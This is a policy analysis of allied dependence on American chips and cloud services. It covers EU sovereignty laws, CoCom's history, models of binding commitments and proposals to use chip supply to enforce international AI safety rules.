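By October 2025, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved about 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software, and by December it had replaced Microsoft Office at almost 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration. The remaining workplaces still needed Microsoft because they used specialist software tied to it. The state's digital ministry expected to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, which would cover that spending in about seven months.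 This comparison probably leaves out the time staff lost while learning new programs.

AI customers face a different problem, because a cheaper supplier may have no servers to rent. Saari and Wu cite average prices of $98 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips from a large cloud provider and $34 from a specialist. Switching to the specialist would cut the annual bill for a hundred servers running all year from about $86 million to $30 million. Big customers can often negotiate discounts, so their saving may be smaller. However, less than 10% of data centre space in Europe's main markets was vacant in 2025, and shortages of power and land have delayed new building in cities such as Frankfurt and Dublin.

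Moving an AI model between two clouds that both use Nvidia chips requires relatively few changes to its code, while moving it to another make of chip can require many more. A government could therefore switch from an American cloud provider to a European one fairly quickly if it found the capacity, but the European provider would still need American chips and might need a US licence to get them.

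### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The act is meant to address Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years and create four levels of assurance for cloud services (summarised in Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*).

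| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | storage and processing in the EU |
| 2 | demonstrated independence from non-EU countries and a transparent software supply chain |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff, though the Commission may recognise foreign providers |
| 4 | full control of the software supply chain and no foreign interference |

Level 1 sets only territorial requirements, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt could meet it. Mondaq expects American providers' special European services to reach level 2, or possibly level 3. Level 4 would in effect exclude foreign technology, but the Commission thinks only 1% of Europe's public services need it. Level 3 could therefore matter far more to American companies than level 4, depending on how many public contracts require it and which foreign providers the Commission recognises.

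On 11 November, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they want accredited auditors to assess providers because they fear the Commission's version would allow "sovereignty washing". The draft is not yet Parliament's position. Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on a text, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

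The EU has also invited bids for large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", and hopes to raise €20 billion of public and private money for them (Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026)). Saari and Wu cite a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt of AI computing. At that cost, €20 billion would pay for a little under half a gigawatt, about a tenth of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

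They also warn that faster permits could mainly help American companies, which can pay for new data centres out of existing income while European rivals borrow. European projects have concentrated on supercomputers for training models, but developers often run the finished models on American clouds. More training capacity would do little to reduce that dependence.

Other critics think the Act puts too much weight on nationality. Before the proposal appeared, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that Europe should build power lines and data centres instead of excluding foreign providers, because there is no alternative to the American-led supply of advanced computing. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises governments to widen their choices without giving up access to the best systems. The four levels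 could fit that advice if governments reserve the strict ones for their most sensitive work.

Some public bodies are buying European services. The Dutch government has signed a framework agreement with Stackit, a German cloud provider that has the same owner as the Lidl supermarkets. The government can leave the agreement if a company from outside the European Economic Area buys Stackit, according to Techzine's *Dutch government selects Stackit, Lidl's sister company, as its cloud alternative*. The European Commission has chosen Stackit as one of four suppliers for contracts worth €180 million over six years. That averages €30 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn from cloud services in Europe.

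### Lost revenue and interrupted services

On Synergy's 2024 figures, a complete break would cost those three companies about €43 billion a year in revenue. Their customers would suffer sooner, since hospitals, tax offices and banks could lose systems they use every hour. European providers could not simply take over, because they have 15% of the market and would need to grow almost sixfold to serve the American companies' customers as well as their own.

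As in the dispute over ASML, Washington has little reason to order a complete cutoff. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats in July 2026 to rebut talk of a "kill switch" over European services. Sanctions on a single customer cost American suppliers far less than a complete cutoff would. The ICC's evidence-review contract, for example, was worth only $500,000 a year to its American supplier.

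The indirect cost could be much higher if other customers became worried. The three companies would lose about €430 million a year if a case like the ICC's led Europeans to move just 1% of their business elsewhere. That gives the companies good reason to lobby for exemptions such as General License 14. But the US government decides whom to sanction, and it may value putting pressure on the ICC more than the companies' sales.

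The providers have taken specific steps to reassure European customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if necessary. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, staffed by EU residents and designed to keep operating if cut off from the rest of Amazon's network.

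These measures could give customers time to look for alternatives. A court challenge might delay an order for months, and a partner with the code could keep existing systems running in the meantime. Microsoft can also cite its service to the ICC, which continued after the 2025 sanctions. In October 2025 the company said that nothing prevented it from carrying on.

Microsoft has promised to fight an order to suspend its operations in Europe, but that does not commit it to disobeying one. The promise also may not help an individual customer, like Khan, whom American companies are no longer allowed to serve. And a partner cut off from Microsoft's engineers would have to find and repair security flaws in a huge body of code on its own.

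## Ways for allies to reduce or balance their exit costs

Microsoft can promise to contest an American order in court, but only governments can reduce what their countries would lose if the United States issued one. An allied government can pay for a second supplier, threaten to retaliate, insist on deciding controls jointly, or ask the United States for a binding promise to limit its power. Much of the evidence on these responses comes from outside the chip industry.

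| Response | Main cost | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | subsidies, higher prices, idle capacity | months for some chemicals, five years or more for an advanced foundry | good for South Korean chemicals, weak for cloud services |
| Counter-threat | retaliation and harm at home | six months to a year for the EU's main instrument | the EU had never used it by January 2026 |
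| Joint decisions | slower and often weaker controls | probably years to negotiate | 45 years of CoCom, with disputed results |
| Binding promise | less freedom for the United States | probably years to negotiate | an economic model, with no test in chips |

### A second supplier with a tenth of the market

Clayton and colleagues argue, using the case of financial services, that a medium-sized economy could withstand much of the pressure from a dominant provider if it could turn to another with even 10% of the market. American officials often take comfort in the small size of China's payment systems, but a disproportionate part of the damage to American power would come as the Chinese share rose from 1% to 10%. In their price formula with $s = 2$, that rise halves the target's loss on the logarithmic measure, while the next ten points remove only a further 15% of the original loss. They cite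 Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and connected to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

A smaller buyer can switch suppliers more easily because the alternative supplier needs less spare capacity to serve it. Britain accounts for about 3% of world demand for cloud services, according to *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute. If a rival provider had 10% of the world's servers and a fifth of them were idle, it could immediately take on two thirds of Britain's demand, but it would have no capacity left for France or Germany. A small alternative supplier therefore protects one country far better than several at the same time.

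The British market also shows why a 10% share may not be enough. Amazon and Microsoft take 70–80% of the revenue, and the combined share of European and other allied providers has fallen from about 26% in 2017 to 10%. Sim and colleagues conclude that these providers can help only partly, mainly with particularly sensitive work. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, and 59% of organisations say their top concern about the market is the difficulty and expense of switching. Clayton and colleagues' model could still hold over the medium run even if a hospital lost its systems in the first week.

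A technically inferior alternative can still help. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, quote an expert who thinks a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version weakened to meet export rules, to match 1,000 H100s. Take a project that would earn $500 million using $100 million worth of the best chips, a gain of $400 million. If a buyer that loses those chips has to spend $k$ times as much on inferior ones, its exit cost in millions of dollars is

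$$\min\big(400,\ 100(k-1)\big)$$

With $k = 3$, the exit cost is $200 million, half what it would be with no alternative. With $k = 5$, the project earns nothing, so the alternative gives no protection. Extra electricity and delay raise $k$ further.

A second chipmaker may also stop for the same reason as the first. A new foundry would need ASML's EUV machines, and its customers might still need TSMC's packaging. Let $q$ be the yearly chance that a shared supplier fails, and $p$ the chance that each foundry fails for reasons of its own. The chance of losing both foundries is

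$$q + (1-q)p^2$$

If $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 5%, a buyer with one foundry has a 14.5% chance of losing its supply in a given year. A second foundry reduces that to about 6%, or to about 2% if its suppliers are entirely separate, but nobody can build such a foundry at the leading edge today. A factory in Hokkaido protects buyers well against an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, but hardly at all against a US export order that applies to the software and tools in both places.

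The 10% argument therefore works best for products that buyers can swap easily and that need few foreign inputs. South Korea had high-purity hydrogen fluoride from a domestic company within months, while Rapidus will have taken five years and trillions of yen to reach volume production with American software and Dutch machines. AI models that anyone can download also fit the argument because, as Sim and colleagues point out in a discussion of Singapore, nobody can withdraw access to them after release.

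### European laws against foreign pressure

The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), known as the Blocking Statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, directly or through a subsidiary. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company harmed by those laws can sue whoever caused its losses. The statute applies only to the laws listed in its annex, all of which are American measures on Cuba and Iran.

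American chip controls on China do not trigger the EU's blocking statute. The European Commission would first have to add them to the statute's annex, and the European Parliament and member governments would have two months to object, or six with an extension. The annex already includes a US rule on re-exporting American goods to Iran, so there is a precedent for listing an export control.

If the Commission added the MATCH Act to the statute's list of foreign laws, ASML could not obey both European and American law. The statute lets the Commission excuse a company when refusing to comply with the foreign law would seriously damage the company's interests. ASML would have a strong claim, since it cannot finish an EUV machine without a light source from San Diego. But if the Commission excused ASML, the company could follow the MATCH Act, and the statute would do little in the most important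 case.

Judges have to make a similar allowance. *Foreign sanctions* (2022), an article by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, describes the EU top court's first ruling on the statute, in December 2021, in a case where Iran's Bank Melli had sued Telekom Deutschland for ending its contracts. The court held that a company that appears to be complying with listed sanctions must prove it had another reason for ending a contract. It also told judges to consider whether restoring the contract would do the company disproportionate harm.

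The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows the EU to retaliate when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, to influence a decision that belongs to the EU or one of its members. The Commission proposed the instrument after China restricted trade with Lithuania over its ties with Taiwan. But Hlaváček (2026) points out in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire* that the same test applies to allies and rivals.

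The MATCH Act appears to meet the definition of coercion because it threatens to restrict Dutch exports unless the Netherlands adopts matching controls. The EU must also consider whether the foreign government has an internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Washington could point to Chinese military use of advanced chips and to the negotiating period in the bill, so a finding of coercion is not certain.

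The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have eight to ten weeks to confirm the finding by qualified majority. Negotiations and another vote follow, after which measures can take up to three months to apply. The whole process takes at least six months, according to Associated Press' *What the EU’s ‘trade bazooka’ is and how it works* (2026), which is longer than the 150-day deadline that allies would face under the MATCH Act. However, the EU can start the process while a measure is only a threat, and have its response take effect on the day the threat is carried out.

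Winning enough votes may be a bigger obstacle than meeting deadlines. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from GTPO, a European trade observatory, counts 27 documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The widest episode affected only seven states, and a majority needs 15 of the 27 governments. Other governments can vote to help, but they would risk retaliation over a dispute that had harmed them little. Most governments were sceptical about using the instrument in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland.

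France and Ireland were among the countries that backed the Netherlands over the MATCH Act at a meeting of trade ministers, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. But the French minister said the EU would not rush to take a position, and a Polish minister urged Europe and the United States to cooperate on China.

GTPO proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion has occurred, leaving governments to vote on retaliation. France and Germany have called for a separate rapid-response measure, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Either change could make a threat of retaliation more believable, but neither would reduce the damage from carrying it out.

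That damage depends on the measure. The EU could restrict American digital services, investment or bids for public contracts, according to The Independent's *What are EU anti-coercion instruments?*. Limits on Amazon or Microsoft would hurt European customers immediately. Excluding American companies from future EU public tenders, which are worth some €2 trillion a year, would be easier to bear because existing systems could keep running.

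Washington could respond in areas where Europe has no substitute, such as AI chips or the light sources for EUV machines. A European counter-threat is therefore most useful in a narrow dispute that neither side wants to widen. The EU would be stronger with partners, and the regulation allows the Commission to coordinate its response with other countries facing similar pressure. In the case of the MATCH Act, those countries could include Japan.

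### How CoCom made decisions

CoCom let allies negotiate export controls before they took effect. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran it from 1949 to 1994 as an informal agreement, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted goods and decided by consensus, so any member could block a new control. A member could also request an exception for a sale if the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user.

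CoCom's decisions applied to every member at the same time, but recent chip controls have taken effect in some allied states before others. Lind and Mastanduno note that Chinese companies stockpiled lithography machines after Washington announced its restrictions and before its partners followed.

Consensus is harder to reach in a larger group. If each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, a group of five will all agree 77% of the time, compared with 42% for a group of 17 (CoCom's final membership) and 26% for a group of 26 (the size of Pax Silica). These figures are only illustrative because real governments influence each other, but they support keeping the group small and made up of the countries that hold chokepoints.

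CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members kept the list of controlled exports narrow. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the rules altogether.

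One violation could also lead to another. Toshiba Machine of Japan had refused to sell advanced milling machines to Soviet buyers, but it agreed to sell them after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then supplied machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

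The worst dispute concerned a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions and extended them to companies in Europe. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Their votes in CoCom did not protect them from sanctions that Washington imposed alone, but they were able to resist by acting together.

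Experts disagree about how much CoCom achieved. The economist Philip Hanson judged it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

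Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economy's inability to spread and use new technology mattered more than CoCom's export controls. They advise against a new CoCom for China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They fear that a formal regime would force governments to choose sides, and that South Korea might refuse to join. This is a good argument against a broad regime, but a weaker one against a small group that decides only about lithography, advanced memory and a few other steps, since Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies already face controls on those.

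### What a dominant power gains by limiting itself

Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power can benefit from rules that restrict only its own behaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a partner's AI industry is worth 100 a year if it relies on American chips and cloud services. Its domestic suppliers would then decline, so the industry would be worth only 40 after a cut-off. Washington could therefore demand concessions worth up to 60, leaving the partner with as little as 40.

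A partner that expects this could restrict American products early and support its own suppliers, which would give it an industry worth 60. That is worse than 100 but better than 40, so it does so, and Washington gets nothing. Now suppose Washington can bind itself to take no more than a fraction $\mu$ of the 100. The partner will choose American products if

$$100(1-\mu) > 60, \quad \text{or} \quad \mu < 0.4$$

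A limit of 20% leaves the partner with 80 and gives Washington 20, so both do better than they would without the promise.

In the authors' basic model, every partner cuts itself off completely if there is no promise. They call this result stark, and their general model shows only a tendency in that direction. A payment system or cloud platform is also more useful when many countries use it, so each country that leaves gives the others less reason to stay.

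Some evidence suggests that foreign customers respond this way. After the United States restricted exports of satellite technology, foreign manufacturers began to design American parts out of their products. The American share of the satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Competition may explain part of the fall. AI chips are also much harder to replace than satellite parts, so Washington could probably restrict them further before it lost as many customers.

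The model assumes that the dominant power can bind itself. In practice, securing that commitment is the hardest part, because once a partner's own suppliers have declined, Washington gains by breaking its word. BIS can rewrite a regulation within weeks, while a treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo. A stock of chips and spare parts on the partner's own territory would give some protection even if Washington broke the agreement.

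A binding agreement could include the following terms, none of which appears in the Pax Silica declarations.

| Term | Possible wording | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months' warning before new controls on members | smugglers could use the time to stockpile |
| Installed equipment | repairs, spare parts and existing permissions continue for ten years | a member might let a restricted customer use the equipment |
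| Shortages | every member's supply falls by the same percentage | buyers could inflate their orders |
| Unrelated disputes | no member restricts chips or computing power to win a dispute about something else | governments can relabel a dispute as a security matter |
| Breaches | an independent panel decides, and the member at fault pays compensation | Washington may refuse to let outsiders judge its security decisions |

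Even a simple clause requiring notice before a cut-off could greatly reduce a company's losses. Suppose a company would lose $50 million a month without its supplier and needs 18 months to replace it. A sudden cut-off would cost the company $900 million, but with 12 months' warning it would lose $300 million. Smuggling is manageable if the clause covers only legitimate buyers in member countries and excludes controls on China.

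In a shortage, the agreement could base each member's share on its past purchases, so that members would gain nothing by inflating their orders. If a fire cut the supply of high-bandwidth memory to 70% of normal, each member would get 70% of what it had bought the year before. The International Energy Agency's founding agreement of 1974 contains a comparable arrangement for oil and requires members to hold emergency stocks.

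### The case for American leadership

Supporters of tough controls think American leverage over allies makes the controls work. Suppose each of six allies can earn 10 by selling a machine to China, and each sale does 30 of damage to the group's security, or 5 per member. Every ally gains 5 by selling, whatever the others do. But if all six sell, each earns 10 and suffers damage of 30, which leaves it 20 worse off than if nobody had sold. A leader that can impose a penalty of more than 5 per sale prevents all six sales and makes everyone better off.

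On this view, CoCom's thousands of exceptions and Toshiba's decision to follow the French show what happens when nobody enforces the rules. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, uses a theory of unequal alliances to make the same point, arguing that a sufficiently dominant United States can reward allies that cooperate on chip controls and punish those that defect. Because one supplier's refusal can ruin an embargo, the leader has to be able to get every supplier to comply.

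A single leader can also act faster than a group of allies that must first agree, which matters when Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment before a rule takes effect. IO+ reports that FDD Action, which supports the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". If that is right, the allies would miss their best opportunity to restrict that supply chain by waiting for everyone to agree.

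Duplicating factories is also expensive. If five allies each spend $20 billion on a factory and run it at only 40% of capacity, they have spent $100 billion on output that two full factories could have produced for $40 billion. Sim and colleagues think medium-sized countries can't afford to copy the whole chain, and that trying would take money from schools, health care and defence. It would also leave them less to spend on fields where others might come to depend on them. And an ally with its own complete supply would find it easier to ignore a control that the others needed.

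This is a strong case for letting someone enforce the rules on sales to China, but enforcement does not require unlimited power over allies. In the example, a penalty slightly above 5 is enough to stop the sales. Threatening to take away 100 would not improve compliance, but it would give every ally a reason to build the expensive substitutes that critics of duplication want to avoid. *Silicon Sword* itself warns that too much inequality can trap allies in policies against their interests. Washington could keep its penalties for sales to China while promising not to cut off allied hospitals and factories over anything else. Allies could also pay for two shared factories instead of five national ones.

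### Using the chip supply to enforce AI safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published by Lawfare in July 2024, proposes that allied states use their control of chips to make AI safer. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI in their own countries and share its benefits widely, including with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, possibly by denying them chips.

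One defecting supplier would not necessarily defeat the scheme, because a non-member needs every step of the chain. The damage would depend on what the non-member lacked. China lacks EUV machines and relies on imported high-bandwidth memory, so the Netherlands and South Korea could help it most by leaving. But the United States could still limit what either country supplied by withholding American parts and tools, though memory makers could keep using their existing tools for some time.

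Countries with large data centres could also do harm by leaving. If the UAE left after completing its five-gigawatt campus, the other members could refuse to send new chips but could not recall those already there. A developer that wanted to avoid safety rules could rent computing power there for years.

The United States could defeat the scheme most easily. Its companies develop many of the most advanced models, so rules that did not apply to them would achieve little. If the US government refused to enforce the rules at home, the other members could respond mainly by withholding machines, chips or memory from American customers. That would hurt the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea badly, and Taiwan could hardly risk it while it relied on American weapons. The scheme would therefore be better at enforcing rules on outsiders and small members than on the United States.

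Different members would need different reasons to stay. The Netherlands and South Korea would want a share of the benefits large enough to make up for lost Chinese sales. A country with data centres would need benefits that continue from year to year, such as access to new chips and the best models, because a single large delivery of chips would give it no reason to stay afterwards. The United States would need to know that foreign competitors were following the same rules, which would require inspections in every member country, including its own. A vote on the safety rules would help persuade all the other members to stay, since they would be giving up sales to enforce those rules.

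Denying chips also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Lind and Mastanduno recount that DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled leading American models in January 2025, although the company had trained it on far fewer and less advanced chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit of 800 chips would have to fall to 100 within three years to give the same protection.

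Some later proposals include China from the start. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted an international agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about a fiftieth of the current threshold for the American rental rule. Including China would remove the largest outsider, but China has its own chip industry and could defeat the agreement by leaving or by hiding its clusters. Allied control of lithography would give China little reason to stay if it thought the United States was cheating, so the agreement would depend on each country being able to inspect the other's data centres.
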